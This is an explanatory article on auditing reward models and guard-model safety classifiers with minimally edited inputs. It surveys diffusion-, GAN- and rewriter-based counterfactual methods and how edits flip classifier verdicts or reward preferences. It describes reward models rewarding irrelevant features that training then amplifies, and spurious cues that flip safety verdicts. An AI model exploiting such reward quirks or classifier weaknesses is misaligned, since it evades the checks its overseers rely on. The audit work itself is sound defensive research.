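# Auditing reward models and safety classifiers with minimal counterfactual inputs

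## What is being audited, and what is a minimal counterfactual input?

A counterfactual audit finds out which features of an input drive an AI model's score or verdict. The auditor takes an input, has a generative model alter it as little as possible, runs both versions through the model under test and compares the outputs. If adding a bulleted list raises an answer's score, or changing the dialect turns a verdict from "harmless" to "harmful", the auditor has found a feature that influences the model and can then consider whether it should. The model under test is either a reward model, which gives numerical scores to an AI system's answers, or a safety classifier, which labels text or images as harmful or harmless. Developers use reward models to train language models and safety classifiers to screen what those models read and write, so a fault in either can affect a very large number of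 conversations.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into that number, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

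The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), these labels usually come from human annotators, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice that dates from 1952, links the scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

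Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ (sigma, the logistic function) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the model to make the labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen one's. It doesn't depend on why an answer was chosen, so a reward model can lower it by rewarding accuracy or the presence of lists, as long as that feature separates chosen answers from rejected ones. Lambert points out that only differences in score matter, since adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 2.1 therefore means nothing by itself. It also doesn't show which features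 produced it, and *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to identify them.

The best-known use of the score is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also sample several answers and keep the one with the top score. Both methods favour whatever raises the score, including things nobody meant to reward. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning made models more helpful but also widened the differences between their responses to prompts that varied only in irrelevant demographic details. This happened partly because the reward model's scores shifted with those details.

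### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier that screens a language model's inputs and outputs is also called a guard model. The model described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, receives a written safety policy, a list of unsafe categories and a conversation. It labels the user's last query, or the assistant's last response, as safe, unsafe or controversial, and names the category of any unsafe content. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes two places where guard models operate. At the input, they can block a harmful query before the language model processes it. At the output, they classify the complete response.

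Of the guard models compared in *TRACE* (2026), one also judges the reasoning that a language model writes before its final response, and four can sort prompts into risk categories that the user defines. User-defined categories are important to an auditor because the definition of "harmful" can then differ between customers using the same model.

### Why ordinary testing misses a spurious cue

A spurious cue is a feature that changes the score or verdict even though it is irrelevant to the right answer for the task. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on such a cue. Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which are examples set aside before training, and a model with a shortcut can do very well on them.

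*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed the same pattern, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape. It had learned to use the object's position and ignore its shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and testing on more pictures from the same source can't show which one the network learned.

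Real test sets have the same weakness. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy stays high throughout development. For example, an image classifier could recognise horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. More data from the same source may not help, since Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

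If annotators chose answers with lists more often in a reward model's training pairs, they probably did so in the held-out pairs too, so a model that favours lists will agree with them on both. *reWordBench* (2025) took reward models with top scores on RewardBench, a standard test, and made minor changes to the inputs that should not have affected the ranking of the answers. All of the models proved brittle. A counterfactual input is made in a similar way, but the change targets a chosen feature. For example, putting a list in the answer that would normally lack one breaks the correlation between lists and preferred answers.

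### The nearest plausible input that changes the output

The idea of explaining a decision through an altered input comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to give people an account of automated decisions that required no knowledge of the model's internals. Their example is a rejected loan: the applicant earned £30,000, and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. The wording borrows from philosophy, where David Lewis and others analysed "if S had been the case" by way of the closest possible world in which S holds. A counterfactual explanation, then, is the nearest plausible input that changes the model's output. In symbols, close to those that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) use in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*:

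minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ ∈ M

Here x is now the whole input, x′ the altered copy, f the model's verdict, d a measure of distance, and M the set of plausible inputs, which researchers call the data manifold. A minimal edit flips the verdict or alters the intended feature, and changes as little else as possible. Edits that come close to meeting these conditions also count.

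The choice of distance and the condition on M both affect whether the search returns plausible inputs. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam. With a plain squared distance and no plausibility condition, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling the distance by how much each variable normally varies brought the grades back into range. The counterfactuals also exposed the model's bias, since for black students the nearest input with an average predicted score had a different race. A counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depended on race, but race may still have mattered if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged,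 because a counterfactual reveals only some of the features on which the decision depends.

The smallest change is not always the most informative. Bender and colleagues describe a portrait that a classifier places right on the border between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to scattered, unrelated pixels might change the label, but a clear change to the mouth alone would tell a person more. They prefer changes that involve few meaningful features over changes that are small in total.

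### Adversarial examples and average effects

That scatter of pixels resembles an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, to flip a model's decision by exploiting local quirks of the model rather than a meaningful feature. Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial image "a counterfactual by a different name" because the same search can produce both, though they added that the usual adversarial image lies slightly outside the space of real images. According to the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), the two differ in purpose, since an attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while an explanation should change a few features that a reader can see.

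*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that a mathematical object cannot be defined by the aims behind it, and proposes misclassification as the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. If a classifier of handwritten digits never makes a mistake, altering a 3 until it becomes a 9 still changes its output, which gives a counterfactual. But no adversarial example exists for this classifier, because that would require a misclassification.

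The argument is sound but poorly suited to an audit. When an irrelevant list makes a reward model prefer the worse of two answers, the new preference is a mistake, and a small enough edit of this kind would count as adversarial under Freiesleben's definition. But an auditor needs to know whether the same feature would change the output on many other inputs. Bender and colleagues argue that image classifiers have local irregularities that do not reflect their broader behaviour, even among realistic images. A plausible, minimal edit that flips the verdict may therefore reveal only a local irregularity.

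Repeating an edit on many inputs leads to a different quantity, the average treatment effect: the mean change in output when one attribute is switched on and everything else is held fixed. (An attribute is a feature that words can describe and a reader can judge present or absent, such as "contains a list".) Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define it for reward models as

average treatment effect = E[r(x, answer with the attribute) − r(x, same answer without it)]

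where E is the average over many prompts and answers. They distinguish it expressly from a counterfactual explanation, which concerns a single decision. The two can come apart. A list that adds 0.1 to every score has a definite average effect and flips hardly any comparisons; one that helps some answers and harms others may flip many and average out at zero. Estimating the effect is a problem of its own, because real rewrites never hold everything else fixed. For systematic bias Wachter and colleagues themselves expected large-scale statistics to serve better than explanations of single decisions.

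### What "flip" means for a reward model

A flip is easy to recognise in a safety classifier because the label changes from harmless to harmful or back, but a reward model has no such decision boundary. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the comparison of two answers as the decision. They edit one answer, score it again and compare it with the other, unedited answer. If the preference reverses, the edited answer is a counterfactual. If the preference stays the same, they call the edited answer a semifactual.

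In an invented example, a reward model scores two answers to the same prompt, giving A 2.1 and B 1.6. The difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.62, so the model prefers A with probability 0.62. An auditor then reformats part of B as a bulleted list without changing its content. B's score rises to 2.4, the difference becomes −0.3, and the probability that A is preferred falls to 0.43, so the model now prefers B.

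Whether the verdict flips depends on the rival answer's score as well as on the cue. If A had scored 3.0, the same gain of 0.8 would have lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.65 without flipping the verdict. The flip rate, the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the verdict, will therefore be higher on pairs with close scores, even if the model is equally sensitive to lists in all pairs. He and colleagues avoid this dependence by requiring only that the score move in the predicted direction, up when they add a feature and down when they remove it. Their criterion detects weaker influences, including some that would never change a choice.

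### When is a cue a fault?

So far the invented audit has shown only that lists influence the score. The list may have made B easier to use, in which case the reward model should have raised B's score. In statistics a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, but few machine learning researchers apply that definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found 12 that relied on causality. In the others, a correlation counted as spurious because it would fail on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was one that a person would not use (53), and some papers gave more than one of these reasons. They conclude that whether a cue is spurious depends mostly on what developers and users expect of the model. An auditor has to state those expectations explicitly, and can apply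 three tests to a cue.

An audit starts with the definition of the task. For a guard model, this is the written policy. If the policy prohibits content because of its meaning, dialect should not affect the verdict. For a reward model, it is the instructions to the annotators, though these may not mention formatting. The definition should also cover where the model will be used, since a cue that is reliable at one site may be useless at another. However, definitions have gaps. Geirhos and colleagues observe that for complex problems the intended rule is mostly impossible to write down, which is why developers use machine learning.

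When the definition doesn't settle whether a flip is an error, the auditor can check whether people or an independent judge disagree with the reward model. Readers compare A with each version of B. If they prefer A both times, the flip was an error by their standard. If their preference also switches, the reward model has reproduced a human preference, but the auditor must still decide whether the list is relevant to the task, because it may have swayed the annotators too. An LLM judge, a language model that compares texts in place of a person, is cheaper but may have its own biases. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt with instructions for such judges to ignore the answers' length, their order and the assistants' names. Human judgement is also not always the right standard, since in medicine developers may want a model that does better than people.

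Only a domain expert can assess some cues. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on a metal token technicians place on the patient. The token's position varied between hospitals, so it helped the detector identify the hospital and make a reasonable guess based on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A radiologist can tell whether a bright mark that changes the prediction comes from the disease, the patient or the procedure, but a layperson cannot.

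The same cue can fail these tests in one task and pass them in another. Bell and Wang take a photo of an angler posing with a tench from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. ImageNet's standard task allows each image one of 1,000 labels, which include "tench" but not "angler" or "person". The person holding the fish is a spurious cue for a classifier with that task, but part of the correct answer for a system that has to describe the photo.

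## How are minimal counterfactual images generated?

The simplest way to look for a counterfactual image is to follow the classifier's gradient. An auditor with access to the model's internals can compute the gradient, which shows how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the score for the opposite verdict. The auditor then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises that score, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the verdict flips.

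The search usually succeeds, but with ordinary classifiers the result doesn't explain the decision. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that the search produces an adversarial example, an image altered by noise too faint for a person to notice. The same procedure produces visible, meaningful changes when the classifier has been hardened against adversarial examples. However, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that hardened classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones, and an auditor has to test the classifier in use, even if it isn't hardened.

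Most methods therefore add a generative model, trained on many examples to produce images of a certain kind, to enforce the plausibility condition from the previous section, x′ ∈ M. Some methods search among the generator's internal codes, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. Others edit the pixels but pass each candidate through the generator, which removes whatever doesn't belong in a real image. Either way, a cue that the generator cannot produce will not appear in any counterfactual.

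### StylEx: training the generator with the classifier

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. In StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, a long list of numbers called style coordinates controls the image, and many of these coordinates each affect a single visible property, such as the shape of an animal's ears. An auditor could change one coordinate at a time and see how the classifier's output changes. However, an ordinary GAN is trained without the classifier, so it may have no coordinate for the details the classifier relies on.

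*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which uses the classifier to help train an image generator. An encoder compresses each training image into a code, and the generator rebuilds the image from that code and the classifier's output. Training penalises differences between the image and its copy, and between the classifier's outputs on the two. The second penalty forces the generator to preserve details that affect the classifier's output, even if they cover only a few pixels.

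A procedure called AttFind then ranks the coordinates. Suppose the classifier separates cats from dogs. AttFind takes a set of images classified as cats, raises and lowers each coordinate for every image, and records the change in the "dog" score. It ignores any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions, because its effect is inconsistent. It picks the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest, so later picks account for images that earlier ones left unexplained. To explain a single image, an auditor can list the coordinates that change its score most, or add changes one at a time until the classification flips.

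On 1,000 random images per classifier, changing at most ten coordinates flipped 94% of verdicts about a person's apparent age and 91% of verdicts about whether a leaf was diseased. It flipped only 25% of verdicts about whether an animal was a cat or a dog, and reaching 94% took 40 coordinates because the two animals differ in so many ways. Training the generator with the classifier mattered most where the evidence was subtle. Without it, the share of flipped leaf verdicts fell to 58%. For a classifier of retinal disease, the share fell from 100% to zero because the generator produced only healthy retinas.

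The coordinates were also easy to recognise. For apparent age, the top coordinate added or removed glasses, and every participant who described it used the word "glasses". The main drawback, which Augustin and colleagues raise, is that the GAN has to be retrained for every classifier. They also object that nobody had shown StylEx working on a task like ImageNet's, with hundreds of classes that each need different attributes.

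### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models draw by removing noise. Developers take real images, add random noise in many small steps until nothing else remains, and train a network to undo each step. A single formula gives the noisy image at any step t:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x is the clean image, ε is random noise, and α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. The trained network turns pure noise into a new image, and turns a partly noisy copy of an existing image into a variation that keeps the original layout.

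Guidance steers this denoising. At every step, the method shifts the network's prediction in the direction that lowers a loss, such as

loss = λ_c · (classifier's loss for the target verdict) + λ_p · (distance from the original)

where λ_c and λ_p set the balance between flipping the verdict and staying close to the input. The diffusion model keeps the image plausible while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the other verdict. Because the diffusion model needs no knowledge of the classifier, auditors can reuse it for any classifier in the same domain, which they can't do with StylEx's GAN.

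The classifier has to evaluate half-noisy images, but ordinary classifiers are trained on clean ones. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) explains that they cannot be expected to give sensible gradients on noisy images. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) solves this with DiME, which it presents as the first use of diffusion models for counterfactuals. At every step, DiME runs the diffusion model from the current noisy image all the way to a clean one, computes the classifier's gradient on the clean image and uses it to correct the noisy image. Computing the exact gradient through all those denoising steps would take too much memory, so DiME approximates it with the noise formula above, which implies that the gradient for the noisy image is the gradient for the clean image divided by √α_t.

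The inner runs make DiME slow. With its standard settings it starts at noise step 60, so it needs about 60 denoising steps for the first correction, 59 for the next, and so on. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) puts the total at around 1,800 steps per counterfactual. If the verdict hasn't flipped, DiME raises λ_c from 8 to 10 and then, if necessary, to a final value of 15. FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), avoids the inner runs by using the estimate of the clean image already available at each step. *MaskDiME* (2026) adds masks based on the classifier's gradients to confine the edit to particular regions.

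DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, also uses a quick estimate of the denoised image, which it gets by solving the noise formula for x with the network's prediction of the noise. It scales the gradients of the classifier and the distance term to fixed relative strengths, so that one setting works across images and classifiers, and it starts halfway through a 200-step noising process. With ordinary classifiers, the gradients were still so irregular, even on the denoised estimate, that the image hardly changed.

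So DVCE follows the gradient of a second classifier, hardened against adversarial examples, instead of the tested classifier's gradient. If the angle between the two gradients exceeds a fixed limit, DVCE rotates the hardened classifier's gradient until the angle equals the limit. The limit is below 90°, so a small step in the resulting direction still raises the tested classifier's score for the target verdict.

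This produces realistic images, but the visible edit now comes partly from a helper model that nobody is auditing. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* that observers may credit the tested classifier with knowledge that comes from the helper. For example, a striped coat in a DVCE counterfactual might be a feature that only the hardened helper responds to.

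Luu and colleagues do not use the helper. They compute a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most for the original label and allow changes only in that region, discarding the gradient everywhere else. Their diffusion model also receives the target label as text, so what it has learned about the label's appearance influences the image. Augustin and colleagues had used a diffusion model without class labels to avoid this influence. Another drawback is that the heatmap prevents cues outside the chosen region from appearing in the counterfactual.

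### Filtering an adversarial attack

ACE goes back to the pixel-by-pixel attack at the start of this section and changes what the classifier sees. Before each gradient computation, ACE adds a little noise to the candidate image and lets a diffusion model remove it. Denoising erases the fine, high-frequency patterns of an ordinary adversarial example, so noise of that kind no longer helps to flip the verdict. Only changes that survive the filter do, such as a different mouth. In symbols, ACE minimises

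classifier's loss on F(x′) for the target verdict + λ · d(x′, x)

where F stands for noising and denoising, and d is again a distance. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which is expensive, so Jeanneret and colleagues used a coarse version of the diffusion model and only five of its steps. They repeated the update 50 times.

The denoising filter can also change features irrelevant to the classifier's output, such as the hairstyle when the intended change is a smile. To limit these changes, ACE finishes by marking the regions that changed most and denoising again with a technique called RePaint, which keeps the rest of the image identical to the input.

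In the ACE paper's tests on faces and traffic scenes, ACE flipped at least 95% of verdicts. In the same tests, DiME flipped only 41% of verdicts on larger face images with its default settings, which were chosen for small ones, but 97% with a stronger loss. A low flip rate may therefore reflect poor tuning rather than a classifier whose verdicts are hard to change.

Luu and colleagues argue that choosing the mask by the size of the pixel changes can select the wrong regions, because denoising may alter the style of an irrelevant background more than the classifier's gradient alters the relevant object.

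### SCE, step by step

A generator keeps the search among realistic images, but realistic images can still exploit a local irregularity in the classifier, as the previous section explained. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues built partly from the pieces of ACE, addresses this problem and also looks for more than one explanation. It works as follows:

1. SCE first trains a smooth copy of the classifier. The copy learns to reproduce the original's outputs on altered images, including blends of two images and adversarially changed ones, and its internal functions have no sharp corners. Its gradient reflects the classifier's broad behaviour, which keeps the search from getting stuck in small dips that flip the verdict or block progress for no meaningful reason.
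2. Starting from the input, SCE adds noise, denoises the image and computes the smooth copy's gradient back through the denoiser. It then takes one step along that gradient. The denoiser suppresses the part of the gradient that would lead away from plausible images.
3. A lock undoes any change that repeats an earlier counterfactual for the same input. Without it, repeated searches tend to find the same feature again, and the auditor never learns about the others.
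4. RePaint resets regions that don't need to change. ACE does this only at the end, when the reset can spoil a finished counterfactual. SCE does it after every step, so the whole search takes place among images with few changes.
5. SCE shows the new image to the original classifier, not the copy. If the verdict has flipped, it stores the counterfactual and starts again from the input with the lock updated. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

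Bender and colleagues illustrate the lock with a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second must keep the bow tie and change something else. It removes the hat and leaves the background unchanged, because RePaint favours few changes. Finally, SCE groups the counterfactuals from the whole dataset by direction of change and ranks the groups by the size of their average change, largest first.

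SCE found two ways to flip a blond-hair classifier's verdict. One darkened the hair, and the other changed features associated with being male or female. The second exposed a shortcut that a single search could have missed. Without smoothing, SCE flipped only 2% of verdicts in a test on synthetic images.

SCE still needs a lot of compute. Each counterfactual can require a forward and backward pass through the diffusion model for every gradient step, although SCE stops as soon as the verdict flips. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) reports that SCE struggles to produce more than two counterfactuals for one image, because its lock masks the regions it has already changed. Locking by region also makes it hard for SCE to separate two cues that occupy the same pixels, such as skin texture and overall lighting.

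### When the output is a number

All these methods try to flip a verdict, but some models output a number and have no verdict. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, studied a model that estimates a person's age from a photo. They replaced the target class with a reference value, a number that the auditor chooses. The search then minimises the squared difference

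(r(x′) − reference value)²

where r is the model's output, and stops when the output is within 0.05 of the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. Instead of asking why a photo was classified as "old", the auditor asks what would make this person look 80 to the model.

Ha and Bender tried two search methods. The first, AC-RE, adapts ACE but removes its penalty on distance from the original image, because that penalty kept the image so close to the original that the predicted age barely changed. The second, Diff-AE-RE, uses a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a short code for its overall content and a noise code for fine detail. The search changes only the content code, with a mild penalty for moving far from its original value.

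On face photos, AC-RE made smaller edits, mostly to skin texture. It changed an average of 2.7 of 40 labelled attributes, compared with 3.6 for Diff-AE-RE. However, a separately trained age model agreed with the original model more closely on Diff-AE-RE's images than on AC-RE's, which suggests that Diff-AE-RE's edits relied less on the quirks of one network. Diff-AE-RE also made more unintended changes. In a synthetic test where only the colour of a square should have changed, it moved the square slightly in one image and lost the input's fine noise pattern.

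Diff-AE-RE often added glasses to make young faces look old. StylEx had found the same cue in a different age model. Ha and Bender then tested the cue directly by using a separate image editor to put glasses on people in several photos. The estimated age rose by about seven years on average and by eleven in one case. The effect seemed stronger for men. The number of photos was small, but this test is more convincing than the original counterfactuals, which changed several features at once.

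The relevant features also varied along the scale. For one person whose predicted age was 20, the main change toward 40 was an added earring. Toward 60, the jaw, neck and wrinkles mattered more, and at 80 the lips and eyebrows became thinner. A single counterfactual between two extremes would have combined all these changes.

The same idea applies to reward models because a reward is also a number, even though an answer is text. In the previous section's example, the reward model scored answer A 2.1 and answer B 1.6. An auditor who wants to know what would make B win can set the reference value just above 2.1. Since reward scores have no fixed scale, A's score is a more meaningful target than any round number. The earring example suggests trying several reference values, because a feature that raises a poor answer's score may not raise a good one's. Small gaps are also easier to explain,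 since Ha and Bender found that large shifts in the output required large changes to the image.

### Edits without gradients

Companies often let outsiders query a classifier but not inspect it, which rules out methods that need its gradient. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) introduces TIME, which uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. TIME distils what the classifier associates with each label into a text-to-image model, which then redraws the image to fit the other label.

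TIME is much faster than a gradient search, but it has one direction of change per classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz et al., 2026) shows that if a classifier of blond hair also relies on make-up and gender, the most direct route across its decision boundary changes all three at once. The auditor then can't tell which change flipped the classification.

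Their own method, the disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE), moves along one concept at a time. It builds on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data whose internal representation serves many other tasks. The foundation model turns an image into a vector z. A dictionary lists directions in the space of such vectors, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as hair colour. An edit changes the amount of concept k from c_k to c′_k:

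z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) · v_k

where v_k is the concept's direction. A diffusion model then draws the image that belongs to z′, using a stored noise code to keep the pose, layout and texture of the original.

If the images have attribute labels, DiDAE can build the dictionary with a simple calculation that rotates the axes of the space to match the labels. Without labels, it can use the directions in which the images vary most, or a sparse autoencoder, which learns a much larger set of directions and uses only a few for any one image. DiDAE then moves each coefficient to the largest or smallest value that occurred in a set of real images, because fixed steps were too weak for some images and unrealistic for others. It chooses between the two values by fitting a linear approximation of the classifier to the classifier's outputs and moving towards the other verdict.

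Generating a counterfactual therefore takes one small calculation, one pass to find the noise code, and one pass to draw the image. On synthetic pictures of squares, DiDAE produced 47.8 counterfactuals per second on one graphics processor, compared with 2.4 for FastDiME and 0.02 to 0.03 for DiME, ACE and SCE. At those rates, 1,000 counterfactuals take about 21 seconds with DiDAE and about 14 hours with SCE. On face photos, DiDAE produced 14.3 per second. Its advantage was much smaller on microscope images of tissue, where it produced 0.35 per second, 17 times as many as SCE but slightly fewer than FastDiME. An earlier version by Bender and Morik produced 64 per second on the squares, but its method of recovering the noise code lost some fine detail.

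The quality of the edits is harder to rank. One measure is the share of attempts that flip the verdicts of both the classifier and a separately trained copy, which screens out edits that exploit only one network's quirks. SCE led DiDAE on the squares (92% to 82%) and the faces (97% to 59%), while DiDAE led on the tissue images (58% to 43%). But SCE often flipped the verdict on faces by adding masks and odd textures that made the images no longer look like real faces, and such patterns can flip the copy's verdict too. DiDAE's edits to the same faces changed fewer attributes at a time and differed more from one another, which matters more than the extra flips to an auditor who wants to identify the cue the classifier uses.

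DiDAE can also search an entire dictionary for the directions that a given classifier uses. Bender and colleagues first fit an approximation of the classifier that keeps only a few directions, then edit many images along each. They count a flip only if the real classifier changes its verdict on the edited image and the foundation model confirms that the intended concept changed. In one test, they filtered the training photos so that a water jet distinguished fireboats from lifeboats. The water jet ranked first among the dictionary's 6,144 directions, with 92 confirmed flips out of the 444 that the approximation had predicted. The predictions alone would have been misleading, because only four of the 309 flips predicted for another direction were confirmed.

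Minimal edits remain difficult on varied photographs. A classifier of railway cars relied on a direction that represented tracks, but the edits often redrew the whole scene instead of adding rails. Bender and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that faces and squares are easier because they vary smoothly, whereas ordinary photos fall into separate clusters that an edit has to jump between.

### What each method needs, and what it can miss

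| Method | Access to the classifier | Other requirements | Cues it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| StylEx | Gradients for training, outputs for the search | A GAN trained for each classifier | Features that no single coordinate controls |
| DiME, FastDiME | Gradients | A diffusion model of the domain | Features rare in the diffusion model's training images |
| DVCE | Gradients | A diffusion model and a hardened classifier for the same labels | Features that the hardened classifier ignores |
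| ACE | Gradients | A diffusion model of the domain | Very fine patterns, and large changes of shape |
| SCE | Outputs, plus gradients of a smooth copy | A diffusion model and a copy trained for each classifier | Features that overlap in the image |
| TIME | Outputs | A text-to-image model | Features that it can only change together with others |
| DiDAE | Outputs | A foundation model, a dictionary and a matching decoder | Concepts missing from the dictionary |

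Some of these gaps result directly from the safeguards. ACE removes fine patterns because adversarial noise consists of them, but a classifier may also have learned a real shortcut from camera sensor noise or compression marks. The filter would erase such a spurious cue too, even though it would appear in many images. An auditor who suspects such a cue has to add or remove it directly, as Ha and Bender did with the glasses.

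Other gaps come from the generator's training data. A diffusion model trained only on faces cannot reveal that a classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of a scan. This is a particular problem for image safety classifiers, because developers often filter violent and sexual pictures out of the data for image generators. A generator trained without such content can alter the background of a harmless photo but may be unable to make the photo harmful. It would then change the verdict to "harmful" more easily by altering spurious features than by adding harmful content, and an auditor could overestimate how much the classifier depends on those features.

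## How is an answer rewritten to explain a reward model's choice?

The gradient searches used for images don't work on text, because they rely on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and a word can't be changed slightly. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and an auditor can calculate how a small change in those numbers would affect the score, but the changed numbers usually don't correspond to any word. The auditor has to try whole words instead, and there are many combinations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 500,000 variants that differ in one word and more than 100 billion that differ in two.

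Most of these variants are ungrammatical, and even the grammatical ones rarely change only one thing. Replacing "may" with "will" in "This drug may help" makes the sentence more confident and possibly false. If a reward model then gives it a lower score, the auditor can't tell whether the tone or the error was responsible.

### Earlier methods: masked words and trained generators

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, narrowed the search by hiding some words and having a language model fill the gaps. Their method, MiCE, explains text classifiers. The language model is first trained on texts with a label such as "positive" in front, so it learns which words go with which label. To edit a new text, MiCE hides the words with the largest gradients, puts the opposite label in front and generates 15 versions. It searches for the smallest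 share of hidden words, up to 55%, that changes the classifier's label. If no version changes it, MiCE continues from the three most promising ones, for at most three rounds.

MiCE flipped the verdict on all 5,000 film reviews and changed 17% of the words on average. The edited reviews were about as natural as the originals, judging by how easily another language model could predict their words (a ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no difference). Answers to reading-comprehension questions were harder to flip. MiCE flipped 92% of them and changed a third of the words.

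MiCE, a method from Ross and colleagues, edits a text to change the label a classifier gives it. In one glowing review, it changed only the rating, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched to "negative". Ross and colleagues then looked at 902 edits that changed at most 5% of the words. Ratings were among the words that MiCE removed and inserted far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict, so the classifier had learned to use them as a shortcut. Each edit took about 15 seconds and required the classifier's gradients. MiCE also needs a target label, which an answer scored by a reward model doesn't have, because the answer is only compared with a rival answer.

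Polyjuice, a generator by Wu and colleagues, edits text without using the model under test, so an auditor generates many versions and keeps those that change the model's output most. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on existing collections of sentences paired with altered versions. A user can request a type of change, such as negation or deletion, and mark where it should go.

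*TIGTEC* (2023) objects that many tasks have no such sentence pairs to train on. *AutoCAD* (2022) points out that people still have to label what Polyjuice produces, because it doesn't aim for a particular label. Some of Polyjuice's sentences also contained leftover placeholders, which had to be deleted in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022).

### Fifteen rewrites of each answer

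Newer language models can follow a written instruction to make an answer less polite or more detailed, with no special training. Jiang and colleagues use this ability to explain a reward model's choice between two answers. Suppose the model scores A above B. Their method makes A worse and B better, since changes in those directions are the ones most likely to reverse the preference:

1. The auditor starts with a list of attributes. Jiang and colleagues use 15: avoidance of a direct answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (whether the answer involves private information) and verbosity.
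2. The rewriter, GPT-4o, receives the prompt, both answers and their scores. It lists the words in one answer that are relevant to each attribute, then does the same for the other answer.
3. In a separate request for each attribute, GPT-4o rewrites the answer to make it worse (for A) or better (for B) in that respect. The instruction tells it to centre the changes on the words it has listed.
4. The reward model scores every rewrite, and the auditor compares each one with the unedited rival.

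One comparison therefore takes 32 requests to GPT-4o and produces 30 rewrites. The auditor needs only scores from the reward model. Rewrites that flip the preference are counterfactuals, and those that don't are semifactuals. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model prefers "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend" to "Sounds tricky... maybe read a book?" A less helpful version of the preferred answer, "Revise some things and practise with a friend", gets a lower score but is still preferred, so it is a semifactual. A less harmless version, "Revise bonding types and copy from a friend", is no longer preferred, so it is a counterfactual.

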